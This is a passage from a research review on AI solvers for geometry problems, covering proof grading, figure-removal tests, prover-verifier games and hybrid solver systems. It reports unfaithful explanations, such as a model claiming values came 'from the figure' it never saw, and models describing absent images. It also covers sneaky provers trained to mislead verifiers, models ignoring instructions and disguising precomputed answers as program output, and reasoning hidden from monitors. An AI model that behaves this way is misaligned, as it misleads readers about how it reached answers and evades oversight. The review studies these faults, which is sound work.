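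This is right about marking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's proof deserves full marks as much as Deep Think's. But a contestant writes for a marker who already knows the problem and only needs to be convinced, while a pupil reads a solution to learn something for the next problem. A pupil would mainly learn to work patiently through algebra from Gemini 2.5 Pro's proof.

### How much the grading is worth

Google DeepMind states that IMO coordinators, the people who mark the contest, graded its model's proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. ByteDance Seed also had its score confirmed: 30 of 42 points overall, including 7 of 7 for the geometry problem. OpenAI chose its own graders, three former medallists who had to agree on every score. They gave its model 35 points, and Scientific American reports that only 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher.

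*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, an online post with a discussion, urges scepticism about claims that coordinators had verified AI results. According to the post, company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to judge proofs on the spot. Normal marking involves a confidential marking scheme, the team leaders, and discussion among coordinators to keep the marks consistent. This complaint about procedure is serious, but it matters less for proofs that the companies have published, since anyone can check those.

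The same discussion has some of the few public remarks on how clear the proofs are. One reader found Google's solutions neatly formatted and in polished English, and OpenAI's "written in a weird style" but complete, as far as that reader had checked. Another went through Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected full marks for both companies, despite some wordiness. That reader skipped the geometry problem, finding geometry "very unpleasant" to read through, so the geometry proof got less scrutiny than those three.

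The symbolic proof has a different weakness, because Seed-Geometry both found and verified it. ByteDance's proofs for the other problems were checked by a separate program, Lean. A programming error in Seed-Geometry could therefore affect both the search and the check, which may be what happened with AlphaGeometry's faulty proof from 2020. The 7 points from the IMO are useful as a second check.

### Was it a typical success?

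Huang and Yang cite two earlier tests in which language models did poorly at writing proofs in prose. *Proof or Bluff* (2025) tested models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and MathArena, a project that evaluates models on new competitions, later tested models on the IMO. Leading models often committed logical fallacies or relied on superficial shortcuts, and none reached a bronze medal.

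For the 2025 IMO, MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and pick its best one for human graders. Even with this selection, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6% of the marks, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. In Huang and Yang's pipeline, the same three models solved five of the six problems. The published proofs are therefore the result of repeated drafting and checking, and a single answer from one of these models would have been much less reliable.

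Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold medals shouldn't have surprised anyone. By its account, an earlier version of Deep Think had already solved a medium-hard problem from the USA olympiad in May, and older models were close. This makes the success on Problem 2 look less like luck, but the evidence concerns olympiad mathematics in general rather than geometry in particular.

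Human-graded evidence about geometry is scarce because the contest has so few geometry problems. Kovács and colleagues count one or two on Euclidean geometry each year from 2014 to 2025, or 18 in twelve years. Symbolic solvers have a longer record because old problems are a fair test for them as long as the training data excludes those problems. Seed-Geometry solved 43 of 50 olympiad problems, and AlphaGeometry2 had solved 42 of the same 50. Seed-Geometry also solved 22 of 39 harder problems that experts had proposed for the contest. AlphaGeometry2 is known to have solved 19 of those, but its developers had not published results for all 39.

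Formal proof has changed the most since the summer of 2025. That July, ByteDance and Harmonic both solved Problem 2, the geometry problem, outside Lean, and *Seed-Prover* gives Lean's weak support for geometry as the reason. In December, ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) reported complete Lean proofs of the first five problems, including Problem 2, in 16.5 hours.

GPT-5.6-Sol proved Problem 2 from the 2026 olympiad in Lean in a single round of work, according to Shen and colleagues. The finished file proves every step, keeps the audited statement unchanged and relies only on three of Lean's standard axioms. This establishes process correctness for the formal statement more firmly than any panel of medallists could. But Huang and Yang point out that most mathematicians can't read formal proofs without special training.

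## Explanations that do not show where the answer came from

A reader can check a proof without knowing how the system found it. Solutions to school problems often depend on a value that the writer has read off the figure, which is harder to check. Dai and colleagues reproduce three answers in which Gemini 2.5 Pro refers to a figure it never received.

The questions come from MathVista, a public test that collects maths questions with pictures from 28 older datasets. Instead of the picture, Gemini got the output of a diagram parser, a program that turns a drawing into formal statements. Each time, the parser had put the marked angle in the wrong place or missed it.

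| Question, in short | Parser's description | Gemini's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle ABC is inscribed in a circle with centre O. Find angle ACB. | Angle BOA is 35° | "From the figure", angle OAB is 35° |
| In a circle with centre O, chord AC is parallel to radius OB. Find angle OAB. | Angle OBP is 50° | "From the figure", angle BOC is 50° |
| AB is parallel to CD. Find angle 1. | No angle given | The figure "shows an angle of 135°" |

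Dai and colleagues suspect data contamination: that the test questions were in Gemini's training data and Gemini recalled what the figures showed. They print only the opening words of each answer.

### Recall or repair?

In the first question, OA and OB are radii, so triangle OAB is isosceles. If angle OAB is 35°, so is angle OBA, and angle AOB is 180° − 70° = 110°. An angle at the circle is half the angle at the centre on the same arc, so angle ACB is 55°. With the parser's description, the angle at the centre is 35°, so angle ACB is 17.5°.

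Gemini could have changed one version into the other without relying on memorization. The parser had the right number and the right triangle but put the angle at the wrong corner. A model trained on many school exercises might treat 17.5° as an unlikely answer and move the 35° to the corner where such exercises usually put it.

The second question gives a better reason for a repair, because no figure fits the description. The parser added a point P, apparently where AB crosses OC, so angle OBP is the same as angle OBA. If that angle is 50°, so is angle OAB, because OA and OB are radii. AC is parallel to OB, so the alternate angle BAC is also 50°. The parser also placed AP inside angle CAO, which makes that angle 50° + 50° = 100°. But CAO is a base angle of the isosceles triangle OAC, so it must be less than 90°. Assigning the 50° to angle BOC instead of angle OBP removes the contradiction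 and gives 25° for angle OAB.

The third question is the best evidence for recall because the description contained no number to correct. The answer could still be a lucky guess, since 135° is common in exercises about parallel lines. Dai and colleagues call these "a few suspected cases" and don't report how many questions they looked through. A long enough search would turn up some lucky guesses. MathVista also has multiple-choice questions, so answer options could have suggested the value if the prompt included them.

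Gemini could also have estimated the angles from the points' pixel coordinates, at least in the first two questions, if it received the prompt that Dai and colleagues wrote for their own system. That prompt includes the coordinates, with an instruction not to calculate with them. Dai and colleagues don't state which prompt Gemini received. In the same prompt, they instruct the model to explain, where necessary, how it took key information from the diagram, which would encourage phrases like "From the figure".

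So recall is likely for the third question and unproven for the other two. Changing a number in the parser's description would show whether a model repairs the description or recalls the original question. If the description of the first figure gave 40° instead of 35°, a model that repairs descriptions would write that angle OAB is 40° and answer 50°, while a model that recalls the original would still write 35° and answer 55°. Dai and colleagues report no such test.

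### Every step correct, and still unfaithful

Suppose Gemini finished the first solution in the way shown above. Every statement about the angles is true of the original figure, and a pupil could easily follow the argument. A grader like GeoLaux's, which has the figure and the official solution, would mark every step correct. This fault is different from the wrong steps that GeoLaux found in solutions with right answers.

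The only false claim is that the 35° came from the figure. Gemini may have recalled that value, or recalled the answer, 55°, and written steps to reach it. It may instead have repaired the description, overruling the input. The solution is unfaithful in each case because the explanation leaves this out, and a reader can't tell which case applies.

Whether the answer came from memory or from repairing a bad description hardly matters to a pupil who has the figure, because the lesson about radii and inscribed angles is sound. But it does affect how well Gemini will do on next year's exam, since memory won't help with new figures and repairing bad descriptions might.

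### Taking the figure away

A simple test for this kind of unfaithfulness is to remove the figure and ask the question again. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with questions about medicine, science and everyday images. They first asked 200 questions about pictures they had not attached. On average, the leading models of late 2025 confidently described the missing pictures more than 60% of the time.

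They then ran six established benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university subjects, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 50% of the questions correctly without images and 68% with them. These questions have four options, so part of the retained accuracy comes from lucky guesses.

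When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. They suggest that a model acting as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when told to guess. The descriptions it writes look the same as descriptions of real images, so they conclude that neither accuracy nor written reasoning can show that a model used the image.

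Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *The Role of Visual Modality in Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning*, using GeoQA, a set of mostly multiple-choice questions that, unlike those benchmarks, is about plane geometry. GPT-4o scored 58.9% with the figures and 57.7% without them. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which can't process images, scored 68.0%.

They also trained a small model on geometry problems, and it scored 68.0% on GeoQA when trained with the correct figures, 71.0% with figures shuffled between problems, and 68.2% with no figures. Shuffling or removing the figures greatly lowered most such models' scores on MathVista, so the result depends on the test.

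A correct answer given without the figure is suspicious only when the figure holds a fact that the solver needs and the text lacks, as in Dai and colleagues' three questions. The text of olympiad problems contains everything the solver needs, and Chervonyi and colleagues conclude that diagrams are not critical to solving them.

Test designers can create such questions on purpose. The survey *Plane Geometry Problem Solving with Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025) describes how the benchmark MathVerse moves information from the text into the diagram. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 46.8% on MathVerse with the diagrams and 25.4% without them.

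### Changing the figure, the numbers or the text

Altering the figure is a stricter test than removing it, because a model could detect that a figure is missing. For each of 429 questions, Liu and colleagues made a second picture that looks similar but changes the correct answer, for example by swapping the labels G and H. The leading models gave the same answer as before in more than half the cases.

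The answer may stay the same because the model ignored the picture or because it failed to detect the difference. Liu and colleagues favour the second explanation and attribute the failure to the part of the model that encodes images. In either case, a solution that appears to rely on the position of G in the new figure misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

Redrawing a problem's diagram tests whether a model relies on familiarity with the original. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compares geometry problems with their original diagrams to the same problems with newly drawn ones. It suggests that models may benefit from having seen diagrams in the style of textbooks and public tests, and that they lose this advantage when the diagrams are new.

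*ChitraMiti* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) tested numbers and wrong hints on school geometry problems in Bengali, each with a diagram and a written description of it. Five models did about equally well with and without the diagram when they were given the description.

Removing the diagram and replacing every number in the description with a placeholder lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score only from 28.4% to 26.5%, while LLaMA-3.2-11B's fell from 17.5% to 7.5%. Gemini's small loss doesn't prove that it was guessing, because the question itself may still have contained the numbers it needed.

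To give the models a wrong hint, Reza and colleagues changed one spatial relation in the description and left the correct diagram beside it. A model that checked the text against the diagram should have detected the mismatch. Accuracy fell by 2.2 to 12.0 points, depending on the model. The best of the five models was already wrong on about two thirds of the problems before the change, so Reza and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that the altered text misled even the strongest model on most problems.

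These models followed a false description even though they were given the correct diagram, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went against a false description without any diagram. The difference may come from the models or from how well known the problems were, since MathVista has been public for years and the Bengali test is new.

All these experiments measure what the answer depends on. Testing an explanation also requires comparing that with the stated reasoning. For example, the prompt for the isosceles triangle with 40° at A could add that a classmate got 80° for angle B. If the model now answers 80° and supports it with an argument about base angles that never mentions the classmate, the explanation is unfaithful. If the answer stays at 70°, the hint had no visible effect, but the model may still have reached 70° by a different method from the one it wrote down. These tests can expose an unfaithful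 explanation but can't prove that one is faithful.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) labels an answer by comparing it with the answer the model gives without the image, then tests whether the label can be recovered from the model's internal activity. The label is only a proxy, because the output alone never shows whether the model used the image when it was provided.

Another approach is to train models to flag missing evidence. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, across ten base models, such training reduced answers based on missing or wrong images from 45–88% of cases to 3–18%. However, the trained models sometimes declined when the image was fine. A model trained this way should respond to the question about parallel lines with a request for the angle.

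### What it costs to make solutions checkable

An explanation can also fail by becoming impossible to follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which this happened. The experiment used models from the GPT-4 family and school arithmetic word problems, not geometry.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes how researchers first rewarded a strong model only for correct final answers. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised ones.

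The researchers then trained the strong model (the prover) together with a much weaker one (the verifier), in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns one for incorrect solutions that do.
3. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so the same trick stops working.

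In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. An early sneaky solution calculates 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and the father 75. Its arithmetic is all correct, so a reader has to go back to the problem to find the mistake.

By the end of this training, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those the model had written before it. But the model gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correct answers alone. The researchers call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% without it.

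The size of the tax may depend on the method. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they used one text as both the model's working and its explanation, and suggest having a second model write the explanation. Kim and Lee tried this, also on school arithmetic. Their solver got 57.0% of the problems right, and a separate "translator" that rewrote its solutions got 56.9%. A model they trained using Kirchner and colleagues' method got 22.3%.

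Kim and Lee didn't test the rewritten solutions on people, so their experiment shows that rewriting preserves accuracy but not that it makes the text easier to check. Rewriting also makes faithfulness harder to judge. They call a translation faithful if it ends in the same answer as the solver's solution, and 99.8% did. A translator could replace the solver's whole argument with a different one and still meet that definition.

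Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this distinction. They call a solution legible if a reader can check whether it is correct, regardless of how the model reasoned. They argue that in high-stakes settings correctness matters more than understanding the model. That priority is reasonable for an arithmetic problem, where all the facts are in the text. The prose about the inscribed triangle would probably pass their test too, if the checker had the original figure.

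### What a trace records

A model may also give no written reasoning at all. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the UK AI Security Institute's report for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes.

A symbolic solver's trace can't leave out the working in this way. From the parser's description of the inscribed triangle, a solver would wrongly answer 17.5°, but the trace would list "angle BOA = 35°" as a given fact, and anyone with the figure could quickly find the mistake. From the second description it could answer 50°, since OA = OB makes angle OAB equal to the false 50° at B, and the trace would again show where the number came from.

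With the third description, the solver would have no angle to calculate with, so it would return no value. If a test script then picked an option at random, as in the Inter-GPS experiments, the solver's trace would contain no step that produced that answer.

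## A language model given a solver's deductions: the Zhongkao experiment

A solver that gets a faulty description of a figure returns a wrong value or none. Dai and colleagues built a system that avoids this problem by having a language model write the final solution. A parser turns the diagram into formal statements, and a theorem module derives facts about the angles. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model that can't process images, then gets the problem text, the statements and the facts, and writes a solution in ordinary language. The test problems come from the Zhongkao, the Chinese school exam that GeoLaux also uses.

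### From the diagram to a list of facts

The parser finds line segments with a neural network and circles with standard image processing, and places points where these cross. It attaches labels and marks to the figure as Inter-GPS does. It also records the order of points along each line and circle, since facts about angles often depend on that order. Exam diagrams can be inaccurate, so the text takes precedence. If the text calls ABCD a rectangle, the parser adds the parallel sides and right angles, whatever the drawing looks like.

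The theorem module works in FormalGeo's language. It first adds facts that the parser's statements imply. For example, if A, B and C lie on one line, and B, C and D do too, it adds that all four points lie on that line. It then searches for places where a theorem from its library applies, and this search can be very long.

The paper's example is a theorem about an M-shaped path ABCDE. In its usual form, if AB is parallel to DE, the middle angle BCD equals the sum of the angles at B and D. The theorem takes four segments as input. A figure with 7 points has 7 × 6/2 = 21 possible segments, so there are 21 × 20 × 19 × 18 = 143,640 ways to choose the four in order.

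Most of these combinations make no sense because the segments must form a path. Dai and colleagues therefore fix the order in which points may appear, and use known parallel and perpendicular lines to rule out more combinations. They don't report how many remain, but we can work out the number for this theorem. Only 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 2,520 combinations form a path through five different points. If the figure has just one pair of parallel segments, with no endpoint in common, 24 combinations are left, which are 12 paths counted in both directions.

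The module then keeps only the facts relevant to the problem. The paper doesn't explain how it decides which facts are relevant. Judging relevance is hard here because the module doesn't solve the problem, so it can't work back from a proved goal as AlphaGeometry's trace-back does.

The surviving facts go into R1's prompt in ordinary language, for example "angle ACB = angle AOB / 2", with the name of the inscribed angle theorem. R1 then works alone, and no program checks its solution.

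### One problem solved twice

Dai and colleagues illustrate the effect with a short problem. Lines l₁ and l₂ are parallel, with l₁ above l₂. Triangle ABC has AB = AC and a right angle at A. Vertex A lies on l₁, vertex B on l₂, and BC crosses l₁ at D. Angle 1, between DC and l₁, is 70°. The task is to find angle 2, between BA and l₂.

In the first run, R1 had a correct description of the figure but no derived facts. It spent more than 22,000 tokens on the problem and used coordinates:

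1. Let l₁ be the line y = 0 and l₂ the line y = −h. Put A at (0, 0) and B at (b, −h). Turning AB through 90° puts C at (h, b).
2. The direction from B to C is (h − b, h + b), so cos 70° = (h − b)/√(2(h² + b²)).
3. Solving this for the ratio h/b gives about 2.146.
4. The tangent of angle 2 is h/b, so angle 2 is about 65°.

This is correct, but R1 then tried to find a geometric shortcut, discarded its calculated result and answered 20°. It may have subtracted 70° from the right angle. The paper's caption suggests calculation errors as a possible cause, but the largest error in the printed steps is a rounding error in the third decimal place. R1 gave a wrong answer after a sound derivation, which is the opposite of a false positive.

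In the second run, R1 also received the module's deductions, including this one, where G is a point on l₂ to the right of B:

- angle 2 + angle ABC + angle CBG = 180°.

Angle ABC is a base angle of an isosceles right triangle, so it is 45°. Angle CBG and angle 1 are corresponding angles, so angle CBG is 70°. Therefore angle 2 = 180° − 45° − 70° = 65°.

The coordinates contain the same argument in disguise. Dividing the two components of the direction in step 2 gives tan 70° = (h + b)/(h − b), and so

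- h/b = (tan 70° + 1)/(tan 70° − 1) = tan(135° − 70°).

The 135° is 180° minus the base angle of 45°. If R1 had kept the expression exact instead of switching to decimals, it would have reached exactly 65° with sound justification.

### Scores on three sets of exam problems

The first set has 89 problems from 2023 and earlier, and the second has 83 from 2024 and early 2025. The third has 105 from the official 2025 exams in provincial capitals and other major cities. Dai and colleagues wanted recent problems because a model may have seen older ones in training.

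| System | Input | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Text, parsed figure, angle facts | 92.13% | 74.30% |
| Full system, majority of three runs | The same | 93.26% | 78.31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text and image | 94.38% | 73.49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | Text only | 88.39% | 67.87% |
| OpenAI's o1 | Text and image | 82.02% | 56.63% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by two problems on the first set. The full system leads by two thirds of a problem on the second, a fraction because its score there is averaged over several runs. Majority voting widens that lead to four problems, but Gemini was scored without it. The paper also says the vote sets a new record on both sets, although its table shows Gemini ahead on the first.

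For the third set, the researchers used the exam's own points for each part of a problem. The full system earned 88.4% of the points and Gemini 87.2%. The word "comparable" in the paper's abstract describes all three results well. The stronger claim in the conclusion that the system can surpass Gemini depends on very small differences.

R1 without the figures beat o1 with them on both the first two sets. The text alone must therefore be enough to solve most of these problems, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a system uses diagrams.

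The scores measure only whether answers are correct. Even on the third set, a part earned full points for a correct answer and none otherwise, whereas a human examiner would also check the working. The scoring rules don't cover proofs, although the first set includes some. Fu and colleagues found wrong steps behind many correct answers to Zhongkao problems, so two systems with nearly equal scores could differ a lot in how many sound solutions they write.

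### Are the solutions clearer?

Dai and colleagues claim that their system writes clearer, more human-like solutions and relies much less on coordinates. Their evidence is the pair of runs on the parallel-lines problem. They don't count how many solutions in the three sets use coordinates, with or without the module, or report testing the solutions with readers.

The two runs also aren't a like-for-like comparison, because the paper summarises R1's working for the first, including its doubts, but prints the key steps of a solution for the second, without indicating how much working came before them. A pupil would normally see only the finished solution, and R1 might have written up the first one neatly if it had been confident in its answer.

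The second solution is easier to follow, and a pupil who knows about parallel lines could check it in a minute. But it makes a small mistake when it introduces D as the point where the extension of BC meets l₁. B is below l₁ and C is above it, so D lies between them and BC needs no extension. The angles are still right, but a strict grader of steps could count this showcase example as a false positive.

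In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) measured part of what the Zhongkao paper claims. They had a judge model decide which of two correct solutions to the same competition problem relied less on heavy calculation. Like Huang and Yang, they noticed that models often solve geometry problems with coordinates, complex numbers or trigonometry.

They then simply asked eleven models for solutions with lighter calculation. The typical model gained 250 rating points, enough to win about 65% of comparisons with a model that previously had the same rating. The median loss of accuracy was 2.3 percentage points, though one model lost 13.4. These figures cover several areas of mathematics, not only geometry.

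The Zhongkao experiment lacks a control in which R1 receives the parsed figure without the solver's deductions, plus one sentence asking it to use school theorems instead of coordinates. If that made R1's solutions just as readable, the improvement could not be credited to the theorem module. The existing prompt forbids R1 to calculate with the points' pixel positions, but still lets it choose its own axes, as it did in the first run.

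### Nothing makes the model use the facts

The derived facts narrow the module's own search but can only guide R1, although the paper describes them as the main mechanism for constraining R1's reasoning. R1 can ignore them, solve the problem with coordinates and then write up a proof about angles.

In the second run, R1 probably used the supplied equation, because its solution repeats it almost symbol for symbol. A stricter test, which the paper doesn't report, would supply a false equation and check whether the answer changes.

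Experiments outside geometry suggest that instructions often fail to stop a language model from doing the solver's share of the work. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, gave three reasoning models scheduling, planning and logic problems. The prompt told each model to write a program to find the solution, and not to solve the problem itself. In 85% of cases, the model's working contained attempts to solve the problem anyway. Explicit warnings reduced the share of the working spent on these attempts by only about a quarter.

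Hiding the numbers worked much better. When the researchers replaced times and places with placeholders and gave the real values only to the finished program, such solving fell by 97%, with no loss of accuracy. In the Zhongkao system, R1 gets every number in the problem, so it can always do the whole calculation itself.

The usual programs also show why this matters for faithfulness. Amonkar and colleagues found 47 that only printed an answer the model had already worked out. The output of such a program looks like the result of a search. When the model's answer was wrong, the program's was wrong too.

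### Parser or theorem module?

The full system solved on average 3.3 more problems than R1 alone on the first set and 5.3 more on the second. R1 alone had no description of the figure, no derived facts and a different prompt, and any of these three differences could explain the gains. Dai and colleagues report no scores with the parser but without the theorem module, which would have separated the effect of the description from that of the derived facts. They also don't break the gains down by type of problem. The module derives only facts about angles, but only 17 of the 89 problems in the first set ask mainly for an angle, and 38 ask for a length. Angle facts can help to find a length, for example through similar triangles, but the module should help most with the angle problems.

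There is better, separate evidence for the parser. On the third set, it got all the relations the researchers checked (points on a line, points on a circle and the positions of angles) right in 81 of 105 problems, compared with 23 for the vision model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. In the 24 problems where the parser fell short, the theorem module started from relations with at least one error or omission, so some of its "verified" facts may have been false. R1 probably still earned points on some of these problems, since the system's overall scoring rate was higher than 81 out of 105.

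In *Geoparsing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models that can see the figure a parser's formal description of it as well, without any theorem module. On Geometry3K, the textbook problems used for Inter-GPS, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 50.1% to 60.2% and GPT-5.2's from 84.5% to 86.4%. A good description alone can therefore produce gains as large as those in the Zhongkao experiment, though the strongest model tested gained little.

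*Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) provides the missing comparison for a different system, in which a language model translates the problem and a symbolic solver computes the answer. Training the translator on feedback from the solver raised accuracy from 74.9% to 79.5%. Adding a second model that proposes extra theorems for the solver to verify raised it to 86.4%. The theorem step therefore contributed more than the training, but its results went to a solver that had to use them, whereas a language model could ignore them.

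The Zhongkao comparison is also dated, since R1, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are all from 2024 or 2025. In 2026, Petrov and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol gave correct and complete solutions to 93.4% of 382 competition problems, against 60.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is itself newer than the Gemini 2.5 Pro used in the Zhongkao test. Models have also become better at reading diagrams, but more slowly. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash described 63.9% of plane figures without any error, and GPT-5.2 described 55.8%. Newer models may therefore still benefit from a better diagram parser even when a list of angle facts no longer helps them.

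### When does dividing the work help?

Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Multi-Agents Solve Better Than Single?*, studied the split between reading a figure and solving the problem. In their divided set-up, one model writes a formal description of the figure, and a second solves the problem from that description and the question. Both are language models, so this tests the parser half of the Zhongkao design and not the theorem half. A problem counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Each cell gives the score of one model working alone, then the score with the work divided:

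| Solving model | Geometry3K | MathVerse | OlympiadBench | We-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.2 → 60.1 | 52.2 → 46.2 | 52.4 → 61.8 | 43.1 → 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 68.7 → 72.1 | 66.7 → 67.8 | 57.9 → 64.6 | 54.4 → 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.2 → 83.9 | 75.1 → 74.7 | 73.8 → 71.3 | 61.2 → 62.9 |

The two Qwen models improved in seven of eight cases, and Gemini got worse in three of four. Sobhani and colleagues conclude that dividing the work helps open models more than strong closed ones.

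A simpler explanation is that the Qwen models relied on a stronger model's visual perception, since Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote all the descriptions in this table. Only the Gemini row compares a model with a divided version of the same model, and there the division mostly lowered the score by a point or two.

Another of their tests supports this reading. With Gemini's descriptions, the text model Qwen3-8B solved 79.5% of the Geometry3K problems. With descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it solved 42.3%, fewer than the 53.2% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved alone. Dividing the work therefore helps when the describing model interprets diagrams much better than the solving model. R1, which cannot process images, is the extreme case. Poor descriptions can make the results worse, and some errors came from descriptions that were too detailed or partly wrong and led the solving model to misuse an angle label.

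The other half of the question is when a symbolic solver helps. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, compared GPT-4o's own written reasoning with programs that it wrote for a solver:

| Task | Own reasoning | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, working back from the answer to a missing number | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| School arithmetic with very large numbers | 69.1% | 78.0% |
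| Logic-grid puzzles | 28.2% | 71.7% |
| Deductions from everyday science facts | 81.8% | 27.4% |

The solver figures are for the best program format tested on each task. He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when a problem needs a large search but little implicit reasoning. A logic puzzle states all its rules, and the difficulty is in trying the combinations. The science problems rely on unstated common knowledge, so the translation is incomplete.

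GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before answering. The case for solvers is weaker with newer models that do, even on puzzles. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested four reasoning models, including R1, on three kinds of planning problem and on logic-grid puzzles. Translating the problem into a program did worse than solving it directly in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task. Most of the faulty translations they examined misstated a condition, such as when somebody is free.

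None of these tasks is geometry, but the distinction also applies to geometry. An olympiad problem that needs new points involves a huge search, so AlphaGeometry's engine is worth using. The parallel-lines problem needs almost no search. R1 had already found 65° by itself but lacked a justification for it.

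## Omni-Geo: a language model proposes steps and a solver executes them

In the Zhongkao system, R1 could ignore the solver's facts, and no program checked what it wrote. In Omni-Geo, from October 2026, a language model can suggest steps throughout the solution, but the solver carries them out and keeps the record. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State*, use the same program for plane geometry, solid geometry and conics (curves such as ellipses and parabolas).

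### How a step enters the solution

The language model first translates the problem in stages, starting with the objects, then the conditions in the text and diagram, and finally the goal. It is then prompted to compare the translation with the original problem and repair any errors.

The translation becomes the starting point of a shared state. This state holds the known facts, the equations, the goal, a list of unproved assumptions and a ledger of what each fact rests on. New steps come from two sources:

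- **The solver** lists theorems whose conditions match known facts. It has fewer than 200 rules.
- **The language model** reads the state, writes a plan and extracts up to three steps from it. A step can apply a theorem, add a point or assert an equation. The model gets at most three turns per problem.

To choose between them, the system gives each source a score:

- score = average return + 1.5 · √(log(1 + N)/(1 + n)).

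n is the number of times the system has tried this source, and N is the number of times it has tried either source. The second term favours the source the system has used less. The return is an estimate of progress between 0 and 1, or 0 if no suggested step passes the checks. The system makes this estimate before it carries out the new steps, so among steps that pass the checks, a useless one earns its source as much credit as a useful one.

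Every step goes through the same admission checks, which reject steps that are wrongly formatted, use unknown symbols, duplicate or contradict earlier ones, or assert the answer directly. The solver then executes each accepted step on a copy of the state, so a bad step affects only its own branch of the search.

### Four steps on one triangle

Xu and colleagues don't print a complete solution, but a small made-up problem can show how their rules work. Triangle ABC has AB = AC = 5 and BC = 6, and the task is to find its area. (Textbook formulas would solve this faster.)

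1. The language model proposes M, the midpoint of BC. B and C exist and M is a new name, so the step passes. The ledger marks M as the model's construction.
2. The solver applies the midpoint theorem and gets BM = MC = 3.
3. The language model asserts that the area is ½ · BC · AM. This passes because it links the goal to other quantities. "The area is 12" would fail, because the goal is its only unknown.
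4. The solver applies the law of cosines twice. In triangle ABC, cos B = (25 + 36 − 25)/60 = 0.6. In triangle ABM, AM² = 25 + 9 − 30 · 0.6 = 16. So AM = 4 and the area is 12.

The answer, 12, is right, but the equation in step 3 holds only if AM is perpendicular to BC, which no step has shown. The equation is therefore an open obligation, meaning an assumption that the solver may use before it is proved. One more deduction would prove it. Since 4² + 3² = 5², the angle at M is a right angle, so AM is a height and the area formula follows. If the search stops when it reaches 12, the equation remains unproved.

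If AC is 7 instead, the same four steps give AM = √28 and an area of about 15.9, but the true area is about 14.7. The asserted equation is false for this triangle, and the solver would detect the error only if it also calculated the area another way.

### What the soundness theorem covers

Xu and colleagues prove that an answer follows from the translated problem together with any open obligations the answer depends on. When no obligations remain, the answer follows from the translated problem alone. For the second triangle, the theorem guarantees only that the area would be 15.9 if the asserted equation were true. The theorem assumes that the rules are sound and the ledger is complete, and it doesn't cover mistakes in the translation.

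The new midpoint M would apparently count as open too, since it isn't in the original problem. Assuming that M exists is safe because every segment has a midpoint, but an asserted equation can be false. A simple count of open obligations would therefore mix safe assumptions with risky ones.

The system labels each result as grounded, open or "procedural", and Xu and colleagues don't treat procedural results as proofs. But they count a test answer as correct whenever the solver reaches the goal and the value matches the reference. They don't report how many correct answers had each label.

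### Where the accuracy comes from

| System | Plane (FormalGeo7K) | Conics (Conic10K) | Solid (SolidFGeo) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 71.6% | 78.2% | 61.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 85.4% | 82.4% | 65.4% | 77.7% |
| Omni-Geo with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.2% | 88.5% | 89.8% | 90.8% |
| The same, without the model's constructions and equations | 80.9% | 65.0% | 68.6% | 71.5% |
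| The same, without admission checks | 87.8% | 79.5% | 82.6% | 83.3% |
| The same, with one-pass formalisation | 84.3% | 79.0% | 80.5% | 81.3% |

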